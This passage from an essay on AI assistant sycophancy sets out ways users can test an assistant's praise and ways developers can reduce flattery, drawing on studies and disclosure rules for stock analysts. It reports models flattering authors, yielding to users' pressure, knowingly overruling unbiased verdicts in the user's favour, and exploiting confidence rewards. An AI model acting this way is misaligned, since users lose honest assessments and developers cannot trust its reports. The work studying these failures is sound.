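The test should repeat the old request word for word, in a new conversation with the same memory settings, because even a small addition can change the result. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that one added instruction to cross-check claims raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2% in two older open models. If a user asked "What do you think?" about the nineteen praised drafts but asks the assistant to look for errors in the test, the test will probably make the old praise look more reliable than it was.

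An assistant may be able to detect a fault that it didn't report. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that its system, which keeps a log while it reads a paper, sometimes recorded an error in the log but left it out of the final review. After a miss, the user can ask about the faulty passage and, in the same way, about a sound one. If the assistant identifies the fault and finds none in the sound passage, it could have reported the fault earlier. The miss is still a reason to rely less on its unprompted praise.

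An assistant that complains about everything will catch every planted fault, so the user also needs to submit the undamaged draft, in a separate conversation. In Litvak's test, the more successful systems generally made more comments, and GPT-5.5 averaged 50 to 70 per paper, but Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues submitted undamaged papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the complaints about them were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

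### Arguing the other side

Users can also use Buchan's method and defend the opposite view in a new conversation. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 personal conflicts, telling each one once from each side. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini told both parties they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of the conflicts. The share rose to 62.7% when the model was instructed to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

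A user can test an assistant's agreement by presenting opposite views in separate conversations. If the assistant agrees in one that the narrator's motive is clear by the second chapter and in the other that it isn't, its agreement on that point is worthless. The test works only when the two views can't both be right. An assistant that supports both cutting a scene and keeping it may think either would work. Consistent answers are weaker evidence than contradictory ones, because an assistant may also answer consistently out of a fixed preference that has nothing to do with the draft.

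Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, propose a subtler version. The user opens several separate conversations while still undecided, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in the rest. If the assistant supplies conflicting evidence to suit each lean, it may be sycophantic. In their mathematical model, the strength of the feedback between user and assistant is the assistant's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. Above a critical strength, a slight lean grows into a firm conviction. Because a user's change of mind could be partly their own doing, they should compare what the assistant said in each conversation. Nobody has yet tried the method on real users, and in the model a somewhat sycophantic assistant could pass if the feedback is below the critical strength.

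### Hiding who wrote the draft

A user can also submit the same draft twice, once as their own work and once as someone else's. When Naveed and Fain added "I wrote" to a request, the baseline assistant's feedback became warmer in 79.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding "I did not write" made it warmer in 45.6%, close to the 50% expected if the words had no effect. If the assistant still praises the draft when the user says someone else wrote it, the praise wasn't meant to please the user as its author.

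Pretending to dislike the draft would go too far, because the assistant would probably replace flattery with equally empty criticism. When Naveed and Fain's prompt expressed dislike, the baseline's feedback was warmer in only 2.2% of comparisons. The assistant could also recognize the real author from stored memories or a familiar character's name.

An assistant can pass this test without judging anything. Alharbi gave two models 165 conference papers, either with the authors' names removed or with affiliations to famous or obscure institutions. The affiliations made no significant difference to the scores, mainly because the models gave nearly every paper the same score. With the names removed, average scores for clearly weak, borderline and clearly strong papers all fell between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

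### Asking for a ranking

The user can ask the assistant to rank the drafts instead of asking whether each one is good. Like the seller with two goods, a biased adviser can sometimes compare things credibly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, showed that this holds for a ranking of several similar items. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, the same economists showed that even an adviser who wants the same outcome whatever the truth is, as a pure flatterer does, can always make some credible comparison.

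A truthful ranking becomes more precise as the list grows. Suppose each of nineteen drafts is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1. The draft ranked tenth then has an expected quality of 0.5, with a typical error of 0.11. The typical error would be 0.29 with no advice and 0.26 after praise from the earlier adviser who exaggerates by 0.2.

A hint about which draft the user prefers would spoil a ranking, just as it spoils a choice between two drafts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that a professor ranking students for an employer may move a less appreciated student above one the employer already expects to be good. A user should therefore not reveal which drafts have won praise elsewhere. The user should also insist on a complete ranking, because advisers sometimes gain by putting several items in one top group.

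Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that direct comparisons can reveal judgements that separate scores hide. When GPT-5 scored two answers to the same question separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, but only 3.9% tied when it compared the answers directly. When the separate scores had tied but the reference labels rated one answer better, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. *Before the Action* (2026) found a similar contrast in scientific subjects, where 95–98% of scores were at least 4 out of 5, and suggests that models find it easier to pick a winner than to give a low score.

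However, asking for comparisons doesn't always improve the ranking. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess the abstracts of 232 conference papers. Its direct ratings identified only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the acceptance threshold, while ratings based on head-to-head contests identified 66.4%. Yet both methods ranked the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the human scores. The direct ratings were mostly just too high. A user who has kept an assistant's grades can therefore learn something by sorting them, though ties may limit how much, since 87 of the 232 papers shared the top score.

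A ranking can't show whether even the best draft is good. The user can fix this by adding pieces whose outcome is known, such as a story that an editor accepted and one that several editors rejected for good reason. A draft that ranks below the rejected story is probably in trouble, however warmly the assistant describes it. It also helps to repeat the request with the order reversed, since many models favour whichever item comes first or last.

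### Objecting without a reason

Users can also answer praise for a draft with only "I don't think this works." If the assistant then condemns the draft without pointing to anything in it, the praise depended on the user's approval.

An assistant may reasonably change its verdict a little when a user objects. To measure whether models change too much, Atwell and colleagues asked them for a probability before and after giving them new information, then compared the second probability with the one given by Bayes' rule. A user can make the same comparison roughly. Suppose the assistant gives a draft an 80% chance of being sound, and the user objects to 60% of faulty drafts and 40% of sound ones. The objection should lower the odds that the draft is sound from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. An assistant that drops to 30% has given the objection far too much weight.

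A user learns little from seeing an assistant stand firm once. When Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini whether it was sure of its factual answers, it made an incorrect change in 4.2% of cases when instructed to put accuracy first and in 15.4% when instructed to put agreement first. If we count all the other cases as standing firm, the model stood firm only 1.13 times as often under the accuracy instructions. A user can learn more by raising the same objection, without giving reasons, to work the assistant has praised, some of it known to be sound and some with a known fault. If the assistant withdraws its praise equally often in both cases, it is responding only to the objection.

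### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an assistant detects faults of a certain kind with probability p. It will catch all of n planted faults with probability pⁿ. The usual 95% lower limit on p is the value at which such a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

With one fault caught in one trial, the limit is 5%. The table also shows what each limit implies for praise if 70% of the user's drafts are sound and the assistant never criticises a sound one:

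| Faults planted, all caught | Detection rate is at least | Chance that a praised draft is sound is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 79% |
| 5 | 55% | 84% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 29 | 90% | 96% |

The objection to the twentieth draft doesn't qualify for the top row. The user learned of that fault only from the assistant and would never have counted one it missed, so the objection proves only that the detection rate is above zero. A planted fault is a fair test because the user knows about it whatever the assistant says.

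To show that an assistant catches at least 90% of faults, a user needs to see it catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if one miss is allowed. Even an assistant that catches 95% of faults would get through 29 without a miss only 23% of the time. If a user plants ten faults and the assistant catches eight, the user can conclude only that the rate is at least 49%.

Telling an honest assistant from a pleasing one takes far fewer tests. In the earlier two-type calculation, the record of nineteen compliments and one objection favoured the pleasing assistant by 55 to 1. That assistant catches one fault in six, so it would catch three planted faults in a row only once in 216 tries, while the honest assistant would catch all three every time. Three catches would therefore turn the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of honesty, but only if the planted faults are typical of the user's mistakes. If all three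 are as obvious as the worst sixth of those mistakes, the pleasing assistant will catch them too, and the odds won't change.

The trials should also be separate. Five errors in one paragraph are close to a single trial, because one careful reading of that paragraph might reveal them all. A user who wants to know about both plot holes and weak dialogue needs enough trials of each. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the misrepresented citations, so its overall rate of 61% was too low for the first and much too high for the second.

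### Checking the reasons

Twenty-nine trials are a lot of work for someone who only wants to know whether one draft is sound. Sometimes the user can check the assistant's reasons instead, and the result is the same whether the assistant is honest or a flatterer. If an assistant approves a program because it returns the right output for ten listed inputs, the user can run it on those inputs. If it approves a historical claim because a certain book supports it, the user can check the book.

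Zubeldia and colleagues built SKEPTHICAL, a reviewer that automates such checks. It tests equations with computer algebra, runs code to recalculate figures and reads the cited papers. On astrophysics papers it caught 46.7% of misrepresented citations, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. An assistant may not have checked a source even when it could, so a user should ask for the passage itself. On machine-learning papers SKEPTHICAL had no such advantage, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature well.

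Checking can also expose praise that has no basis in the work. In Alharbi's experiment, half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had never received. An author would notice this at once, but praise for "vivid imagery" is harder to recognize as baseless because it would fit almost any story. The user can ask which image the assistant means and what it adds to the scene.

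Reasons usually support an objection better than an agreement. One contradiction is enough to show that an argument fails. To show that an argument works, the assistant would have to rule out every serious fault, and accurate remarks about its strengths don't do that. Chandra and colleagues' selecting assistant never said anything false, so a user could have checked every fact it offered, found them all correct, and still ended up believing the wrong answer.

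The user can reduce this risk by deciding what to check before the assistant replies. For an essay, they might choose six paragraphs at random and ask the assistant to state the claim in each, quote the evidence for it and name the strongest objection. The assistant then can't discuss only the paragraphs it finds easiest to praise. If the evidence holds up in all six, the user has good reason to trust those paragraphs and some reason to trust the rest.

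A user can't look up reasons that are matters of taste, but the assistant can often turn them into predictions. If it says the ending of a user's story is surprising but fair, it is predicting that most readers won't guess the ending and won't feel cheated by it. The user can give the story to five friends, stop them before the last page and ask what they expect to happen.

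## How can an assistant be built so that its agreement depends on the work?

A user can only test an assistant, but its developer can change how it reaches a verdict. The verdict should depend on the quality of the work, and not on who wrote it, how proud they are of it or what they hope to hear.

*SyPS* (2026) describes a test of whether an assistant's replies stay the same. It presents each situation in eight versions. One is neutral, six add a line in which the user sounds confident, for example, or unsure or eager for validation, and one asks for an independent judgement. The situation never changes, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the added words. An assistant that praised everything would pass, as it would pass Sharma and colleagues' test, so the developer also has to submit the same draft with and without a planted fault. Suppose three assistants approve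 drafts at these rates:

| Assistant | Sound draft, proud user | Sound draft, doubtful user | Faulty draft, proud user | Faulty draft, doubtful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | 98% | 40% | 95% | 35% |
| Praises everything | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Honest critic | 95% | 95% | 15% | 15% |

Changing the user's mood reveals the flaw in the assistant in the top row, and damaging the draft reveals the flaw in the one in the middle row. A developer who ran only one of these comparisons could mistake a useless critic for a good one.

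The assistant can still use some of what it knows about the user. It should judge a story differently if the user says it is for six-year-olds, and it can break bad news more gently to someone who is nervous.

### Why a quota of objections fails

Even if rare disagreement is a bad sign, making an assistant disagree more often doesn't help if its objections don't depend on the work. Suppose it objects to 20% of drafts at random. It then approves 80% of sound drafts and 80% of faulty ones, so the likelihood ratio of its approval is 80/80, or 1. The ratio for its objections is 20/20, also 1. A user who thought a draft was 70% likely to be sound should still think so after either verdict.

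An assistant that already notices some faults gets worse when it is given a quota of objections. The pleasing assistant from the earlier calculations objects to 5 drafts in 100, all of them faulty. To meet a quota of 20, it picks another 15 at random from the 95 it used to approve, and about 11 of those are sound. Of the drafts it still approves, 74% are sound, the same as before, but only 45% of its objections are now correct, down from 100%.

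The quota would still make the assistant look more honest. A user who heard four objections in twenty drafts and applied the earlier rates for the honest and pleasing assistants would put the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of honesty. A quota is also unfair to good writers. If 95% of a writer's drafts are sound, even a perfect judge with a 20% quota must object to 15 sound drafts out of every 100 it reads.

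### Hiding the user from the judge

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a precaution called blinding, which is similar to marking exams without seeing the candidates' names. They tested it on GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 disputes they wrote between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. Every prompt contained both accounts in full and asked which side the model would take. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so a model that judged the dispute on its merits would have supported the same person under either label.

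Both models favored the user. GPT-4.1's log-odds of supporting a person were 9.3 higher on average when that person was the user, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen the difference was 16.1. Instructions were a poor remedy. Qwen stayed strongly biased towards the user whatever the researchers told it, and GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself. The copy had read about "Person D" and "Person Q" and couldn't tell which was the user. Qwen adopted the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Seeing the verdict reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction had, but a significant amount remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes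 knowingly sycophantic. "Knowingly" may be too strong, but the models had an unbiased answer in front of them and were more likely to overrule it when it went against the user.

A developer could remove that opportunity by passing the copy's verdict to the user unchanged and letting the first model choose only the wording. To judge a draft, the copy would receive the text and any facts relevant to its quality, such as the intended readers, but not the user's hopes or stored profile. The developer would have to build this step in, because the models in the experiment rarely consulted a copy about the disputes on their own, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

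Simpler substitutes for withholding the user's opinion don't seem to work. In a related experiment on decisions such as loan approvals, Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know a person's race and gender. The average gap between its answers and the ones it gave when it really didn't know grew from 3.9 to 9.2 on the log-odds scale. Telling a model that the user won't see its answer doesn't help much either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that four recent models deferred to a user's false belief roughly as often when they were told that only a private grader would see the reply, so what matters is whether the model has read the user's opinion.

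Removing every trace of the user can be difficult. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own redacted prompts in the loan experiment, up to a third still contained gendered pronouns. A memoir reveals even more about its author. Blinding also can't give an assistant a standard it lacks. The models in Alharbi's experiment didn't know who had written the papers and still gave nearly all of them similar scores.

### Training the assistant to ignore the user's opinion

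Blinding requires an extra call to the model for every verdict. Consistency training instead tries to train the model to give the same answer whatever the user prefers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence stating the user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. Nobody has to write target answers for this method, because it uses the model's original ones.

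The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on the same kind of question without a suggestion:

| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion, before | After | Accuracy without suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
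| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The strongest model gained least, partly because it had less room to improve. Training the model on its own answers was important. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on prompts without suggestions fell to 66.4%. A second version of the method, which matches the model's internal activity instead of its words, reduced sycophancy about as well.

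Irpan and colleagues point out that consistency training assumes the original answers are good. If an assistant gives nine out of ten to every draft that arrives without comment, the training will teach it to give nine out of ten to drafts from proud authors too. This stops the user's attitude from affecting the score, but the score still won't depend on the quality of the work.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two open models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They used hints such as "I believe the answer is B", some right and some wrong. The training reduced the influence of correct hints 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as that of wrong ones, leaving aside one combination of version and model in which it hardly reduced the influence of wrong hints.

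Ignoring an author's hints about their own opinion is not much of a defect in an assistant that critiques drafts. A bare hint contains no argument, and authors already know what they think of their work, so they learn more from a verdict that ignores their opinion. It would be a problem if the assistant also ignored their reasons.

A more practical problem is that the training worked mainly when the hint came before the question, where the researchers had put it. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the four versions reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. This matters because users often paste in a draft and then add that they are proud of it. When Gupta and colleagues varied the hint's position during training, both models improved on hints at the end of the prompt, but the larger model lost half the benefit on hints at the beginning.

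The training also seems to weaken the habit without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads through which a hint influences the answer. After training, they reset those heads to the values the heads would have had without the hint, which corrected 60–91% of the errors that hints still caused.

### Making the user's opinion useless as a clue

In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the hint was wrong 80% of the time, so a model could do well by distrusting every hint. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, avoided this by adding claims such as "90% of people choose X" that were right exactly half the time. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with this reward, apart from some points for a readable format:

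| | Model agrees with the crowd | Model disagrees and picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd is right | 1 | −γ₂ |
| Crowd is wrong | −γ₁ | 1 + γ₁ |

The training gives no bonus for agreeing with a correct crowd, because that could teach the model always to agree. After training, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B under misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3% in the main test, and from 63.3% to 68.7% on a smaller validation set. On the validation set, its accuracy under truthful claims also rose, from 71.3% to 78.3%, so it hadn't simply learned to contradict the crowd. It also became much less easily distracted by irrelevant information, which its training had not included.

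The size of the two penalties needs care. Let p be the chance, on the model's own reasoning, that the crowd is right about a question with two options. Agreeing earns more on average only if

p > (1 + 2γ₁) / (2 + 2γ₁ + γ₂)

If both penalties are 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by agreeing only when it is more than 60% sure that the crowd is right. The threshold should be 50%, which requires γ₂ to be twice γ₁. If γ₂ is smaller than that, the reward encourages the model to be slightly contrarian.

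A developer could apply the same idea to drafts by collecting some of known quality and attaching proud or doubtful messages at random. Proud messages would then be as common with faulty drafts as with sound ones, so a model would gain nothing by responding to the pride.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A reward for correct verdicts still gives the assistant no reason to admit doubt. If the draft turns out to be sound, "Sound, and I'm certain" gets the same reward as "probably sound". A reward based on a proper scoring rule corrects this because the assistant's expected reward is highest when it states the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) lists the logarithmic and spherical scores as others.

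*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a reward of this kind by Damani and colleagues, which combines correctness with the Brier score. If the assistant gives a verdict with confidence q, it earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the verdict is right

−q² if the verdict is wrong

Suppose a draft is 70% likely to be sound, as far as the assistant can tell. If it says "sound" with 95% confidence, it earns 0.9975 seven times in ten and loses 0.9025 the other three, which averages 0.43. If it says "sound" with 70% confidence, it averages 0.49. In general, an assistant that is right with probability p, and says so, earns p² on average. It therefore does best by choosing the likelier verdict, stating its confidence accurately and finding out as much as it can about the draft. For the familiar 100 drafts, of which 70 are sound, the average rewards are:

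| Assistant | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Calls every draft sound with 95% confidence | 0.43 |
| Calls every draft sound with 70% confidence | 0.49 |
| Calls 95 drafts sound with 74% confidence and correctly rejects 5 | 0.57 |
| Calls 60 drafts sound with 95% confidence and 40 faulty with 67.5% confidence | 0.72 |
| Judges every draft correctly with full confidence | 1.00 |

The reward penalises both flattery and the well-calibrated assistant that says the same thing every time.

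Some proper rules are unsafe when combined with a reward for correctness. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that a model could avoid it by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. On a draft that is equally likely to be sound or faulty, an honest verdict would score −0.19 on average under such a rule, while a nonsensical reply with zero confidence would score 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models did exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets. With the Brier version, honest verdicts never average less than zero, so a model gains nothing by replying with nonsense instead.

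The gains over ordinary training can be modest. *SanSi* (2026) tested a reward that subtracts the probability a model gave to its answer, which on average has the same effect as the Brier score. With this reward, calibration error averaged 0.076 over three training runs, compared with 0.093 for supervised training, and accuracy was 0.3 points lower.

All of these rewards require the developer to know whether the verdict was right. For drafts, the developer could find out by planting faults or by asking editors who don't know the author. The developer shouldn't rely on the author's reaction, because a proper scoring rule applied to thumbs-up clicks would train the assistant to predict accurately whether a reply will please the author.

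### When resistance becomes stubbornness

An assistant that has learned to resist users may also resist good arguments. If a writer explains that the second chapter already answers the assistant's objection, the assistant should withdraw it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against sycophancy damages a model's ability to accept good arguments, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions from four datasets.

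Each model first answered a question. If it was right, the user backed a wrong answer without giving a reason and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, it received a note containing evidence for the correct answer. The researchers then trained the models on examples of resisting pressure, on examples of accepting evidence, or on both. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates changed by these numbers of percentage points:

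| Questions | Yields to pressure, after training to resist | Accepts evidence, after training to resist | Yields to pressure, after training on both | Accepts evidence, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

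Training this model to resist pressure always made it yield less, but on fact-checking it also made the model far less willing to correct a mistake. On little-known facts, the same training made the model more open to evidence, so the harm was not inevitable. Training on both kinds of example worked better, though across all four models it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B was the hardest to improve. It yielded to pressure in only 17% of cases before training, and training it to resist made it yield more on all four datasets.

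Ma and colleagues found a likely reason inside the models. On questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. They tried to adjust each behaviour using only the part of its internal direction not shared with the other. This raised the number of settings that improved the response to evidence without increasing yielding from 5 to only 10 out of 36.

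*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found a similar pattern in larger models. The researchers suggested an answer that contradicted the model's own and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who looked only at those figures would prefer Opus 5 and miss that it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that told the models not to be sycophantic lowered both rates, even though the prompts mentioned only users.

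The researchers also disabled the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy in each of two open models. The models deferred less to users and kept nearly all their general skills, but they became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources.

These results concern factual answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces overly positive feedback on users' work. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that models represent praise along its own internal direction. A developer may therefore be able to reduce empty praise without making the assistant stubborn about facts.

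*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) came closest to separating pressure from evidence. Its puzzles had exact probabilities, and the prompt stated how reliable the user was, so the same disagreement was real evidence in some versions and worthless in others. Before any correction, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 77% of cases under pressure alone and in 98% when the evidence changed.

Their method runs the model twice, first on a prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in. The researchers then copy the internal activity behind that answer into a second run on the full prompt. In 300 trials, the corrected model resisted pressure and accepted evidence every time. However, someone has to write the prompt without pressure, which is hard when a user's complaint mixes annoyance with a good point. A version that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and accepted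 evidence 97% of the time. When the researchers trained a model only to resist pressure, it accepted evidence in about 1% of cases.

### Output formats that make the assistant discriminate

Developers can also restrict how an assistant grades. If it gives 90% of drafts one grade and 10% another, each grade carries at most 0.47 bits of information on average. If it must sort drafts into five groups of equal size, the maximum rises to 2.3 bits. Unlike with a random quota, the assistant must decide which drafts belong at the bottom. But this format raises only the maximum, since an assistant could also fill the five groups at random.

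The evidence that comparisons help is mixed. Landesberg found that they revealed differences that separate scores had hidden, but in Huang and Zhou's test the two methods ordered papers about equally well. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the stories is good, and a user with only one story has nothing to compare it with.

Reference examples could solve both problems. Suppose editors have ranked 15 stories by quality. The assistant compares a new story with the eighth, then with the fourth or the twelfth, and so on. Four comparisons place it in one of 16 positions, and repeating each comparison with the stories swapped would guard against a preference for whichever is shown first. "Better than the ninth story but worse than the tenth" is more informative than "a strong piece" because the user can read both stories. The developer would have to present the new story like the others,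 with no sign that its author is waiting for the answer. They would also have to replace the examples if they leaked into the training data.

The order of events matters as well. In Yang and Yeung's experiments the model commits to an answer before it meets any pressure, a procedure they call belief escrow, and the researchers measure how far its later answer departs from that one. An assistant for writers could work in the same way:

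1. A copy of the model reads the draft without the user's comments and records a verdict with reasons.
2. The assistant reads the comments and writes its reply.
3. If the reply departs from the recorded verdict, the assistant must name the new fact or argument that justifies the change.
4. The user sees both verdicts.

The third step lets the writer correct a misreading, so recording the verdict doesn't have to make the assistant stubborn. The fourth step matters because Christian and Mazor found that a model that can overrule a blind verdict will sometimes do so in the user's favour. If the two verdicts differ and the assistant gives no good reason, the user can see how much their own comments influenced the second one.

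### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. The Decoder, in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, described an early expansion of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, to 63 pages. In that February 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user, and to be a firm sounding board rather than give easy praise when users wanted a critique of their work.

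OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. They are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to people's circumstances, following social norms and doing work that people can rely on. Social norms might favour complimenting a nervous novelist on a weak chapter, but the novelist can't rely on the compliment if the assistant would have given it to any chapter.

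OpenAI also added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. This could help an assistant learn that a writer prefers blunt criticism. Using memory also calls for care, because Jain, Park and colleagues found much more sycophancy in some models that had a profile of the user. A developer could let memory shape the tone of a reply but not the assessment of the work.

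Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in guidance on praise, where difficult cases are common. Most people can tell that an assistant shouldn't call a dreadful poem a masterpiece, but it is harder to say what it should tell someone who has written a competent but dull one.

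In the January 2026 version of its equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells its model, Claude, not to flatter people or tell even white lies. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it kindly, but it should not create a false impression or be deliberately vague. This is stricter than a ban on false statements, because it also rules out a review that mentions only a draft's real strengths and leaves the author wrongly believing that the draft works.

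Both companies therefore forbid the assistant to tell users what they want to hear, but neither prohibition is enough to make its praise informative. An assistant with low standards can approve a mediocre draft without lying or giving in to the user. To raise those standards, the developer has to show the model what good and bad work look like and reward it for telling them apart.

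## What would developers have to publish for agreement to be readable?

Users can't see how a developer trained an assistant or whether the training worked. To interpret its approval, they would need to know how often it approves good work and how often bad. Investors have long had a similar problem with stock analysts, who rarely rate a stock unfavourably. In 2002 an American regulator began making brokers publish how often their analysts gave unfavourable ratings, and research on that rule gives some idea of what disclosure by AI developers could achieve.

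### Stock analysts as a precedent

Analysts usually rate a company's shares as a buy, a hold or a sell. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that only 4.5% of recommendations were negative. Sells were still rare in June 2026, when Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, counted 12,840 ratings of large American companies, of which 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells.

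Analysts have several reasons to rate companies generously. Any investor can act on a buy recommendation, but a sell mostly concerns people who already own the shares, so buys bring the broker more commission. Managers sometimes stop talking to analysts who rate their company badly. The pressure is greatest on affiliated analysts, whose firms also earn fees for helping the company issue shares.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trading records from the New York Stock Exchange to see which investors allowed for the upward bias in analysts' recommendations. Large investors did not buy more than usual after a buy recommendation, and they sold after a hold. Small investors took both ratings literally and lost money as a result. They also trusted affiliated analysts as much as independent ones. Malmendier and Shanthikumar doubt that inattention explains this, because investors who followed recommendations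 closely enough to trade on them could have noticed how few were sells.

The regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), tried to make the ratings easier to interpret. Its rule, which its successor has published as FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, made brokers include three things in any research report with a rating:

- the percentages of all the broker's ratings that were buys, holds and sells;
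- the percentage of companies in each of those groups that had recently been the broker's investment banking clients;
- a chart of the share's price, marked with the broker's past ratings, if the broker had rated the share for at least a year.

The rule now in force, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, keeps all three.

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, used 438,000 recommendations from 463 brokers to test whether a broker's mix of ratings helps investors to interpret each one. Upgrades to buy from the brokers who least often said buy outperformed upgrades from those who most often said it by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month (University of Michigan, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*, 2004). Shares that the most generous brokers downgraded to hold or sell did 0.46 percentage points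 a month worse than those that the strictest brokers downgraded.

This pattern could arise even if strict brokers were no better at judging shares. Suppose two brokers rank 1,000 shares in the same, correct order, but one says buy for the best 20% and the other for the best 70%. On a scale from 0 for the worst share to 100 for the best, the strict broker's buys average 90 and the generous broker's average 65. The shares they don't recommend average 40 and 15, respectively. The strict broker's average is 25 points higher in both groups. Barber and colleagues also found two nearly equal gaps, which fits the idea that brokers differed mainly in strictness, although real returns are much noisier and their study covered changes in ratings.

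The advantage was hard to exploit. LeCompte, in *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run*, notes that much of it came from small companies, that trading costs might have wiped out the profit, and that both gaps shrank after the disclosure rule took effect.

### What disclosure changed

Brokers gave less favorable ratings when they had to publish them. In the second half of 2002, buy recommendations fell from 60% to 45% of the total, and sell recommendations rose from 5% to 14%. Share prices had been falling, which probably accounts for some of the change.

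*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after this rule and related reforms, hold and sell recommendations became more common but less informative, while buy recommendations became rarer and more informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. A quota of objections could have the same effect on an assistant.

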